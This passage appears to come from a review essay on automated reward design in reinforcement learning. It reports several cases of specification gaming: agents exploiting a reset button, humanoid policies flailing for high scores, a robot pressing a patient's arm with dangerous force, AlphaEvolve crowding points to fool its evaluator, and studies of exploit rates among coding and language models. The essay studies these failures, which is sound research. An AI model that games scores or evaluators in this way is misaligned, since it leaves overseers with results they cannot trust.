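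Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Neural-network learners take minutes to train on this task, so the team used a smaller set of 107 rewards, all written by participants in their second study. Across the six pairings of four algorithms, the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C, so the A2C agents never learned the task. The team had picked this reward because the difference was so large, and 30 further runs with each algorithm reduced it, giving new intervals with midpoints of about 139,000 and 15,000. For one pair of algorithms, A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the metric itself, with no shaping.

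The second study put 30 people in the designer's position. Most were doctoral students at four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The ten best performers earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with the original grid, so the rest got a smaller one of 16 squares.

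To check a submitted reward, the team computed the best policy under it and compared that policy's score on the metric with the best possible score, for all 12 ways of placing food and water in the corners. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants had a valid reward. With food and water in opposite corners, 47% did, and the other 53%, as reported earlier, failed to encode the task. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy was to go and eat when the food was near, but to stay at the water when the food was far away.

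The submitted rewards also depended on the learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy placements. Fifteen of them, or 68%, had abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This test is somewhat harsh, because the team discarded the algorithms and settings participants had chosen for their rewards.

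The participants' remarks suggest why the rewards went wrong. Most (83%) rated each state by how good it seemed, and only 30% considered how reward adds up over time, although the agent maximizes the total. Almost all (97%) added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone.

A search can catch all these faults if it measures F under enough conditions. Averaging over the 12 placements would expose the reward that keeps the agent at the water, and averaging over algorithms and seeds would expose the overfitted rewards. The main obstacle is the number of training runs. Trying each of Eureka's 400 candidates on four algorithms would take 1,600 runs, while retesting only the finalists would take far fewer.

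### What happened when the conditions changed

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, retested finalists in this way, then changed the task and finally the environment. Metoyer published the search protocol, including every planned test of the selected rewards, before running the search. Metoyer used no language model. Each candidate was a set of artificial drives for an agent in a small world of rooms, keys and doors.

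An agent in this study has four needs, one each for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. A need h starts every episode at 0.5, may grow over time, and falls when the matching event occurs. The reward at each step is the fall in a weighted sum:

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

reward = V before the step − V after it

The search adjusts 12 numbers that set the weight of each need, how much an event relieves it, and how fast it grows back. The agent receives the resulting reward on top of the task's own reward for success. F is the success rate averaged over all of training, so agents that learn faster score higher. The search measured F on two tasks that both require fetching a key and opening a door.

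Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which concentrates later candidates around earlier successes, and the other drew candidates at random. With three seeds on each task, the searches took 1,440 training runs. Metoyer then tested the best three candidates from each search on new seeds in another 120 runs, for a total of 1,560.

| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
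|---|---|---|
| Evolved, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| Evolved, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| Evolved, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

All three evolved finalists had ranked above all three random ones, but in the retest they all ranked below them. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky candidates, which would explain why the evolved finalists fell but not why the random ones rose. Metoyer suggests that the fresh seeds may have differed in difficulty. Unlike the error E in the toy model, this kind of error shrinks with more seeds.

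The study then tested E, the evolved finalist with the best retest score, on a task the search had never used, with several closed doors instead of one. Over 20 seeds, E scored 0.457, compared with 0.298 for the best random finalist, 0.064 for an agent with a novelty bonus, and 0.004 for an agent with only the task's own reward. These were the three comparisons registered in advance, and E scored clearly higher in all of them. So a reward chosen by score alone can carry over to a new task.

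A reward that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier study did better still, at 0.768. It had needs for exploring, grasping and opening, and a person had specified which events mattered for this task. Only picking up the key counted as grasping, and only opening the locked door counted as opening. The hand-made reward reliably solved the task on all 20 seeds, compared with four for E. This comparison is confounded because the hand-made reward's need for opening kept growing back, unlike E's. With generic events, on one of the two original tasks, the hand-made reward scored 0.073 and E scored 0.349.

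The last test added one action to one of the original tasks, a press that sets all four needs to zero without penalty. In E, the weights of the four needs add up to about 2.56. Each need is 0.5 at the start of an episode, so V is 2.56 × 0.5², or 0.64. A single press immediately gives that amount, which is also the most this reward can give over a whole episode. After the press, picking up the key gives no reward from the drives, because the need it reduces is already zero and never grows back in E.

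Metoyer used the sign of this figure to predict a collapse before running the test. Agents trained from scratch without the reset action scored 0.829, and those trained with it scored 0.136. The number of seeds that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with no drives had scored 0.286 on the same task with other seeds, so the selected reward seems to have been worse than none when the reset action was available.

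Near the end of training, the agents with the button pressed it on 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behavior had stayed close to random, whereas the agents without the button had settled on a definite way of solving the task.

This result partly supports the stipulation view. F was a good metric throughout, and it showed the failure as soon as someone measured it in the changed environment. Only the reward was at fault. The search could not detect the fault because none of its environments contained the button, so the score of 0.829 is evidence only about environments without one.

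A designer who stipulates F must therefore also specify where to measure it, which is why Singh and colleagues include a distribution of environments in their definition. Metoyer recommends adding anticipated exploits to the environments used for selection. That would have worked here, but someone has to anticipate them, and a designer can't infer the button from scores in environments that lack one. Adding environments also helps only if F is still correct in them. If the new button had switched on the success signal instead of the drives, the score would have risen and the same retest would have made the reward look better.

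### Telling a definition from a stand-in

The view that the success metric defines the task is strongest for games, because the rules determine who has won. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched for rewards in the video game Pong, using three separate metrics. Each candidate assigned 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. For winning, the metric was points scored, and the search chose a candidate that gave a reward only when the ball got past the opponent. For losing, it chose one that never gave a reward, since an agent that learns nothing loses almost every point.

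Even the metric for winning does not quite match the rules. It counts the points an agent scores in 100,000 steps of play but not the points it concedes. An agent that scores 300 and concedes 400 would outrank one that scores 250 and concedes none. But anyone who knows Pong can spot this gap from the metric's definition and close it by subtracting the points conceded. The third metric, which the researchers call cooperation, is the length of a rally. Two evenly matched rivals also produce long rallies, and the rules of Pong don't define cooperation, so this metric is a proxy for a looser idea.

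The first step is to look for a standard independent of F to compare it with, such as the rules of a game or the terms of a contract. Li and colleagues score traffic signals by average delay, which may be exactly the right criterion for a benchmark competition. City officials would probably want to know more, because the average can be the same whether every driver waits a minute or a few wait an hour.

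It also matters who wrote F and why. Stipulation only makes sense if someone with a say over the goal has read F and adopted it. Often nobody has when a search ranks policies by a benchmark's reference reward, as in three of the four suites in BIRD. The benchmark's author wrote that function to help agents learn, with partial credit and weights chosen for training. Using it as F undoes the separation that Singh and colleagues introduced, because it treats one designer's training aid as another designer's goal. It also goes against the advice to define the reward twice, since a function written for training now also measures success.

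A more direct test is to try to earn a high score without doing the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents two simple scripts for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk or crawl. One hops while facing backward and the other rocks in place, and both collect about as much reference reward as high-scoring trained policies. One such script shows that the metric does not define the task, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it does, because there may be an exploit nobody has thought of.

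Finally, a designer for whom F really is the goal has no reason to look at the top-scoring policy before accepting it. Many people who build these systems would hesitate to accept it unseen, and their papers show this. Li and colleagues, who state the fixed-metric view as plainly as anyone, list as a limitation that their system's history contains only text, so a policy could score highly through unnatural movements without the system detecting them. This would not be a limitation if the success rate were all they wanted.

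## How often high scores hide unwanted behavior

Only experiments can settle premise 2, that the metric departs from the goal on behavior the search can reach. If success metrics nearly always matched people's judgments of the policies that searches find, the two-worlds proof would still hold, but few designers would need to worry about it. One way to check is to have people rate those policies and compare their ratings with the scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does this on the four suites of its benchmark, BIRD.

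### Ratings of 257 clips

Two of the researchers rated 257 clips, each showing a single rollout of a policy that one of the search methods had produced. The clips covered 22 tasks, and the team chose them to span a range of scores within each task. Every clip came with the benchmark score for that rollout, so the rating and the score refer to the same behavior.

The raters read the task description, watched the clip and rated it on two five-point scales. Completion is whether the robot achieved the task, and naturalness is whether it did so in the way the rater expected. They rated the MuJoCo clips on completion only. The raters were authors, so they knew the study's purpose, but they did not know where each clip came from.

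The team compared ratings by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of numbers order the same items (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). A rater's first and second completion ratings of clips repeated without warning correlated at 0.91. The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion (24 clips that both had seen) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips).

The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

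| Suite | Clips | Mean score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

On Meta-World, a robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and anyone can see whether it succeeded. On MuJoCo, the scores mostly measure how far a robot travels or how close it gets to a target. The averages are close there too, but the two orderings agree less well because viewers have trouble judging quantities such as speed from a video.

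The correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but often could not tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, they were much harsher than the score, because the reference reward gives credit for upright, forward-moving behavior that they did not regard as walking or crawling. Only the HumanoidBench result supports premise 2, because on Assistax the metric measured contact more accurately than the raters could judge it.

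These figures are rough. The interval for Assistax is so wide that the true correlation could be as high as the one on Meta-World. The interval for HumanoidBench is probably too narrow, because the suite has only two tasks and the team had to resample individual clips as if they were independent. Most HumanoidBench ratings were also near the bottom of the scale, so there is little variation for a correlation to measure. For that suite, the difference between the two averages is better evidence than the correlation.

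The raters gave 75 clips a completion rating of at least 0.75 out of 1, meaning they thought the robot had more or less done the task. They gave 11 of those clips, or 15%, a naturalness rating of 0.25 or less. A metric that always agreed with the raters about completion would still have given all 11 a high score.

The 15% does not estimate how often a search returns such a policy, because the team picked clips to cover a range of scores and a search returns only its highest scorer. The share among top scorers could be larger or smaller.

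### Walking and crawling

The clearest mismatches come from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or to crawl through a tunnel. The reference reward for walking combines an upright standing posture, a speed close to one meter per second, and low effort. The reward for crawling replaces the upright posture with a low body and a position inside the tunnel. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a total reward of 700 counts as success.

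Of the 67 learned policies in the clips, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The illustrated examples flail frantically. The low-scoring policies looked just as bad, which makes this result a little less striking. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on this suite, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence. Still, these nine policies would count as successes in a search that ranks by the reference reward.

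There are two possible explanations for the nine. The metric may be sound, and reinforcement learning may tend to produce strange movements. Or the metric itself may give high scores to behavior that isn't walking or crawling. A better training algorithm would help only in the first case.

The two scripts described earlier, the backward-facing hop and the rocking in place, earn about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. A person wrote both scripts without using a learning algorithm, so their high totals can only come from the way the metric scores movement.

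The control does not show that hopping backward scores higher than an ordinary walk. A good walk might also earn the maximum score, in which case chance differences in training would determine which one the search returned. So training may well explain why a particular policy flails, but the search accepts that policy because it scores well on the metric.

The average forward speed the team reports for this suite would have caught one of the two scripts, because a robot that rocks in place barely moves forward. But average speed does not depend on which way the robot faces, so a robot that hops along the course facing backward could do well on both metrics.

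### A high score and a dangerous force

One Assistax task is to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A searched policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward while, at one point, pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers cite an international specification for robots that work alongside people and conclude that such a force would cause severe pain.

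The reference reward in this case does include terms for contact force, along with terms for distance, orientation, speed and effort. But it is a total over an episode of 1,000 steps, so good performance in the rest of the episode can make up for a brief spike in force. A limit on peak force would not have allowed that offset.

Assistax also includes a separate reward intended to represent human preferences, and the scratching policy scored poorly on it. That reward therefore already covered at least part of what the reference reward missed, but the supervised searches ranked policies by the reference reward. The simulator had also calculated the force at every step, so the event was recorded, as the thrown package was.

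This example does not depend on anyone's preferences about movement. It would also be easy to miss on film, because the raters could not reliably see contact on this suite.

### When odd behavior is an error

The naturalness ratings need more careful interpretation than the force measurement, because they reflect what a rater expected, and expectations are only a rough guide to goals. The team acknowledges that the raters knew these robots better than most people do and that their views may not be typical. The two raters agreed only moderately on naturalness. They were highly confident in all of their naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 60% on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. The team argues that its main claim is negative and that most people would agree about movements this strange.

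The wording of a task sometimes settles whether a behavior is unwanted. "Walk" describes a way of moving, so a robot that hops backward has not followed the instruction. "Open the drawer" describes a result, so a robot arm that hooks the drawer open with its wrist has followed the instruction. A rater who expected it to grip the handle neatly may find this odd without having a reason to object.

In other cases the answer depends on where the robot will work, as with the ugly gait that is harmless only in simulation. One practical test is whether the designer, after seeing the behavior, would accept a lower score to get rid of it. The people who preferred Eureka's slower runner apparently would have. If the designer would not, the behavior may be unexpected, but it is not evidence that the metric is wrong. The team did not ask this question about the 11 clips, which probably include both real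 errors and behavior that is merely unexpected. The ratings can also miss errors that don't show on film, so the 15% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of real errors.

All the clips come from simulated robot control, so they provide no evidence about other fields. The same language model wrote all the rewards.

### More capable agents

The BIRD researchers hypothesize that stronger search methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Part of the background for this hypothesis is an experiment from before language models wrote rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They paired each with a true reward they defined, so they could train agents on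 the faulty reward and measure their scores on both.

They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging the neural networks, whose size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size because the agent had switched to a different kind of behavior.

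One of the sudden drops occurred where cars merge onto a highway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the faulty one used average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed and the average rose. The stopped car never finished its commute.

For most of the nine pairs, the faulty and true rewards correlated positively across rollouts, but agents still exploited the difference. Likewise, the Meta-World correlation of 0.78 in BIRD, measured over clips of all qualities, supports the metric in general, but a search selects from the very top of the ranking, where the correlation may not hold.

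Later work, mostly on language models that write programs or use software tools, does not support a simple rule that more capable agents exploit their metrics more. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on tests they can see and on tests held back from them. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Weak and strong models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished a sound program from one fitted to the tests.

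*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models completed more than 86% of their tasks, so lack of skill does not explain why they avoided exploits. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns against attributing such differences to model size, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. It cites a closer comparison within one family, where the rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested cheated more often as the tasks got harder.

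These studies don't directly contradict Pan and colleagues, who trained every agent on the faulty reward and varied the agents' capacity. The later studies test finished models that different companies trained in different ways. A stronger model may be better at inferring what its user wants and acting on it. A policy network in a reward search can't do this, because it learns only from the reward.

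### A search for polygons

The same kind of fault occurs in mathematics, even where the goal is completely precise. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs a loop much like Eureka's. A language model rewrites the better programs in a population, and an evaluator runs each new program and scores its output. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The evaluator scores the mathematical object itself, so the loop has no separate reward, and any fault in the evaluator is a fault in the search's only standard.

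One of the problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The team asked AlphaEvolve to look for one.

Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, described this in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (2025). The first version of the evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in virtually the same place, so the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

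This works because 12 vertices can sit in three tight clusters of four, one at each corner of a large triangle. From any vertex, the four in another corner are almost the same distance away, and shrinking the clusters brings the differences below any fixed tolerance. The evaluator would accept this polygon as an answer to Erdős's question, but a person who looked at a drawing would see a triangle with crowded corners and know that it didn't answer the question.

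More computing time could not have exposed the fault, because improving the search would only have produced clusters that scored better. People had to recognize that the solution was worthless and change the score. In the version Georgiev and colleagues published, the polygon has a fixed overall size, and the score divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Halving the shortest side therefore quadruples the penalty for the same error, so crowding the points together no longer improves the score.

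The team took similar precautions with the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the shape's path as a list of positions, and an evaluator that checked only those positions might accept a sofa that cuts through a wall while moving from one to the next. So the researchers counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. With that score, AlphaEvolve came very close to the known best sofa. For a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

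Unexpected shapes were welcome here, so a rating of naturalness would not have helped. The researchers also had an advantage over the designer of a walking robot, because a mathematical statement defines exactly what counts as a solution. Once people notice a gap between the statement and the evaluator, they can often close it with exact arithmetic or cautious bounds. Tao still reports that designing an evaluator without exploitable gaps took considerable human effort.

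After the change to the polygon score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four. Mathematicians already knew that polygons with three existed.

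## Whether the language model knows more about the goal than the score does

People could see that the crowded polygon was worthless because they knew what Erdős had asked. A language model is also trained on plenty of text about geometry, and on much more about how people walk, carry parcels and drive. Premise 1 holds that the search ranks candidates only by F and by other data that do not depend on U. The best objection is that if the model that writes the rewards has learned from such text roughly what people want, its proposals carry information about U that F lacks. Eureka's running humanoid looks like an example, since the model added a penalty for effort that was in neither the task text nor F.

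The objection is right about where the candidates come from. But premise 1 is about how the search chooses among them, and that choice can discard the language model's information about the goal.

### Proposing and selecting

Suppose a robot has to push a box across a table, and F is the speed of the box. The designer wants a gentle push, but F doesn't measure gentleness. Speeds are spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.0 meters per second for gentle policies and between 1.2 and 2.2 for rough ones, so rough policies are 0.2 meters per second faster on average. In one round, the model proposes 16 rewards, eight that lead to gentle policies and eight that lead to rough ones.

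A gentle policy can win only if all eight rough ones stay below 2.0. Each does so with probability 0.8, so the probability that all eight do is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Even then, a rough policy may be the fastest, so the overall chance of a gentle winner is only 7%.

The table shows what happens if the model prefers gentle pushing and the search trains 80 candidates, as a single five-round run of Eureka does.

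| Share of rough candidates | Chance of a gentle winner among 16 | Chance of a gentle winner among 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 7% | Under 0.01% |
| One in 16 | 74% | 30% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

A model that proposes a rough push only once in 16 attempts clearly has some information about what the designer wants. In a small search, that is usually enough to keep a rough candidate from winning. In a larger search, rough candidates have more chances to win, and one usually does. The table assumes that the share of rough candidates stays the same in every round, but Eureka's later candidates are revisions of the last winner, so one rough winner would probably lead to more.

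The last row is the critic's best case, because a search can't select a reward that was never proposed. But the model writes rewards, not behavior, and a reward meant to produce a gentle push may still train a policy that shoves.

The example also depends on roughness increasing speed. If roughness had no effect on speed, selecting for speed would not change the model's preference for gentle pushes, and if gentle pushes were faster, selection would strengthen that preference. Something like that may have happened with the humanoid's effort penalty. Selection can remove the model's knowledge when a policy can score higher by ignoring it.

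### What the model sees

The model might preserve its good ideas if it could detect when a revision had made the behavior worse, but Eureka gives it little information for judging this. It receives only the task text, the environment code, some general tips, the last winner's code and the figures in the reward reflection. Ma and colleagues drop older rounds from the exchange to save space. The model never receives a video or any other record of how the robot moved.

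One of their printed examples shows how much these numbers can leave out. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. After the first round, the model proposed a penalty for fast rotation, to encourage stable spinning. With the names simplified, the code is:

```
if spin_speed > 5:
    penalty = exp(-10 * (spin_speed - 5))
else:
    penalty = 0
reward = rotation - penalty
```

The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster. The penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at 6, so the reward discourages speeds just above 5 but barely penalizes much higher ones. The idea behind the penalty was sensible, but the code the model wrote does something else. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

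The next reflection would not reveal the mistake either. The average penalty is close to zero whether a policy turns the object slowly or spins it at four times the threshold. If both policies reached the target equally often and earned the same rotation reward, the model would receive the same numbers for both.

The reflection lists every component, so the model can reveal such a difference by adding a component that measures it. But it would first have to identify the possible problem. Even then, a brief event, such as the spike in force on the patient's arm, may not show up in an average.

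### How closely the rewards resemble a human's

If the model brings knowledge of the task, its rewards should resemble a human designer's from the start. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides relevant evidence by reporting distances from the reference reward, measured with EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2021.

Comparing the code directly would not work, because two rewards can look different and still favor the same behavior. For example, one of them may pay a robot hand for every centimeter it moves toward a handle and charge it the same amount for every centimeter it moves back. These payments cancel out over a round trip, so they can help the hand learn without changing which behavior is best. EPIC first removes differences of this kind. It then takes a sample of steps, calculates both rewards for each step, and finds the correlation r between them.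 The distance is

√( (1 − r) / 2 )

which is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The team ran ten searches per task with each of four methods: Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method. On the ten Meta-World tasks, the distances of 0.2 to 0.3 given earlier correspond to correlations of about 0.92 to 0.82. Random rewards had a distance of 0.65 on those tasks. On four MuJoCo tasks, the methods had distances between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

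On Meta-World, the methods drifted slightly away from the reference reward, by at most 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. On MuJoCo, Eureka and RDA moved away from the reference reward, while the Gran Turismo method stayed at about the same distance. CARD moved closer by 0.10, mainly because its first rewards on two tasks had been little better than random. The correlation between closeness and score was near zero on both suites, but it reached 0.4 on some individual tasks and -0.4 on others.

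So most of the resemblance was there in the first round, before the model received any feedback. This supports the critic, because the model evidently knew things about these tasks that it had not learned from any score. Some of this knowledge may be memorized, since the benchmarks are public and the researchers acknowledge that information about the tasks may have leaked into the models.

Whether the model's knowledge extends to U is a separate question. The reference reward is one designer's training aid, and on HumanoidBench such a reward gave high totals for hopping backward, so a candidate that moves away from the reference could be moving closer to the goal or further from it. The sample of steps is also narrow, because every step came from a competent policy. Two rewards can match on everything a competent robot does but differ on rocking in place, which a competent robot never does.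 A search can reach such behavior, where an unnoticed error is most likely to matter.

The choice of steps may also help explain why Ma and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and the experts'. They used all the steps from a training run, including the clumsy early ones, and did not remove shaping. Their tasks and language model were also different.

### A safety instruction

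The Eureka team ran into the problem with selection when they moved from simulation to a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. This pushes the search toward rewards without safety terms such as a penalty on motor torque. The box example works the same way.

They dealt with this by adding a safety instruction to the prompt, which asked the model to consider terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task. They could have added safety terms to the finished reward instead, but a term with too much weight can make a robot too cautious to do anything useful. The search still ranked the candidates by F in simulation. The team then trained the final policies with domain randomization, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties so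 that the policy can cope with a real robot and floor.

The main test was a four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-meter track at 2 meters per second.

| Training | Safety instruction | Randomized physics | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | No | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka without randomization | Yes | No | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 versions | Yes | Yes | 1.66 | 4.64 |
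| Human design | Not applicable | Yes | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the instruction's effect, because neither policy trained with randomized physics. The two rewards came from different searches, so chance may explain part of the difference. The instruction also did not guarantee safe behavior. The team reused the same reward but let the model choose the ranges for the randomized physics without first testing which values the policy could handle. Fifteen of the 16 resulting policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection.

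GPT-4 wrote the rewards with and without the instruction, so it presumably knew about safety terms in both cases. But its rewards produced a robot that could walk on a real floor only after a person asked for such terms. The comparison does not show whether GPT-4 rarely proposed them without the instruction or whether selection by F removed them. In either case, the people who wrote the instruction knew something that the simulated score did not measure, and they used the instruction to add it to the search. This fits premise 3, which says that detecting such a fault takes information from outside the loop.

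### When the text and the metric disagree

An instruction to move safely is compatible with a metric for speed, but in some of Eureka's tasks the text and the metric specify opposite goals. These tasks come from a benchmark for two robot hands introduced in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the door tasks, the hands have to open or close a double door, and the distance between its two handles shows how far open it is. The success rates below are the ones Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues list for Eureka in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024).

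| Task | What the text asks for | What counts as success | Eureka's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Handles less than 0.5 apart | 1.00 |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Handles less than 0.5 apart | 0.96 |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Handles more than 0.5 apart | 0.00 |

The benchmark's reference rewards show that the text is wrong. They increase as the handles come together in the "Close" tasks and move apart in the "Open" tasks, which matches the task names and the metrics. The text for a fourth task, DoorOpenOutward, also gives a closed door as the goal, but so does the success condition Ma and colleagues print for it, so that case is unclear.

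The mistake probably arose when someone split up the original descriptions. The benchmark paper describes the door tasks in pairs, with phrases such as "a closed/opened door to be opened/closed", and the two halves seem to have been assigned to the wrong tasks. Eureka's description of DoorCloseInward still refers to "these two environments".

In the first two rows, the prompt specified an open door, but the search returned policies that closed it. The scores are consistent with selection having overridden the text, but they do not prove it. The text also includes the name of the task, so the model could have guessed what the metric rewarded. Closing the door is also fairly easy. Sarukkai and colleagues tested a method that used no language model and rewarded the agent for success and for reaching unfamiliar states, and it scored 1.00 and 0.76 on the same two tasks.

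The zero in the third row is also weak evidence that the wrong text misled the model, because the task is probably just hard. Sarukkai and colleagues corrected that description to have the hands pull the doors apart, and their own system still succeeded only 7% of the time.

Because the success rates were 1.00 and 0.96, nobody had much reason to reread the task descriptions. Sarukkai and colleagues rewrote the two "Open" descriptions but kept the reversed "Close" ones. Reversed descriptions still appear in two 2026 papers, *Causal Reward World Models* and the one by Chang and colleagues. The BIRD researchers also report finding inaccurate task descriptions in their work.

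In these door tasks, ranking by F helped because F was right. If F were wrong, the same ranking would override a correct text. If candidates that follow the text keep losing, a person reading the record could take this as a warning that the text and the metric disagree. But the record would not show which to trust, and in the door tasks, someone who trusted the text would have changed a metric that was already sound.

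### An experiment that would settle the point

None of these studies measures how selection affects the model's knowledge over the course of a search. To find out, researchers could run the same model on the same task with the same budget, changing only the rule that picks each round's winner. Some searches would rank policies by speed, and others by speed with a limit on force. A third group would pick winners at random, to show how well the model does from its own knowledge alone.

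People would then rate the naturalness of each round's winner without knowing which rule had produced the clip. With ten searches per rule and five rounds per search, this would take 150 clips per task, fewer than the 257 that the BIRD raters watched. The two HumanoidBench tasks would be unsuitable because nearly all their naturalness ratings were already at the minimum, which leaves little room for them to fall.

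BIRD's recipes ERA-S and ERA-U come close to this design, because they differ only in the ranking signal. But the team compared them by benchmark score and grouped its published ratings by suite instead of by recipe and round.

If the winners chosen by speed looked as natural as those chosen at random, selection would have preserved the model's knowledge, and the critic would be right about that task. If they looked less natural with each round, while the winners under the force limit did not, selecting by speed would be removing that knowledge.

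## Whether an automated judge can replace the human observer

A search can discard a language model's good ideas when the model only writes the rewards and a score determines the winner. The obvious remedy is to have a model choose the winner too, as an automated judge of the rollouts.

Someone who favors this remedy can accept premise 3 and still reject premise 4, since a model trained on human writing may have already learned that hardly anyone wants a delivery thrown. A model can also inspect far more behavior than people can. The main results in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* come from about 1,500 searches, most of which trained 40 policies, which makes some 60,000 policies, too many for people to watch. Human judgment is imperfect too, since BIRD's two raters agreed only moderately on naturalness. On this view, a model can do the inspection that the behavior needs.

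### A judge that watches the robot

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, the only unsupervised method among the six that BIRD compared. RDA was built to design rewards the way a person does, by watching what the robot does and fixing what went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 does all the writing and judging.

1. GPT-5 receives an instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene. It divides the task into roughly five to ten subtasks.
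2. It writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum of components that correspond to the subtasks.
3. Each reward trains a policy, and the system films three rollouts of each policy.
4. GPT-5 looks at 20 frames from a rollout. For every subtask, it describes what the robot did, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
5. The reward whose policy has the highest average score wins the round.
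6. If the robot did something unintended, GPT-5 rewrites the subtask most responsible. It then revises the reward code to address the failures it described.

The loop runs for five rounds. In the package task, the instruction tells a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. One early policy leaned its torso against the box and moved it that way. GPT-5 scored the subtask about placing both hands on the box at 0.5, and rewrote it to require both palms flat on the rear face throughout the push. It then changed the reward, which with simplified names comes to this:

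```
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward    = box_speed_term * both_hands
progress   = distance_term * both_hands
```

The reward function now multiplies the rewards for moving the box by the smaller of the two contact values, so a robot that uses only one hand, or neither, gets almost no reward for moving it.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' handwritten rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They measured success with each benchmark's own check, and alignment with a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the filmed behavior followed the instruction.

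| Tasks | Reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
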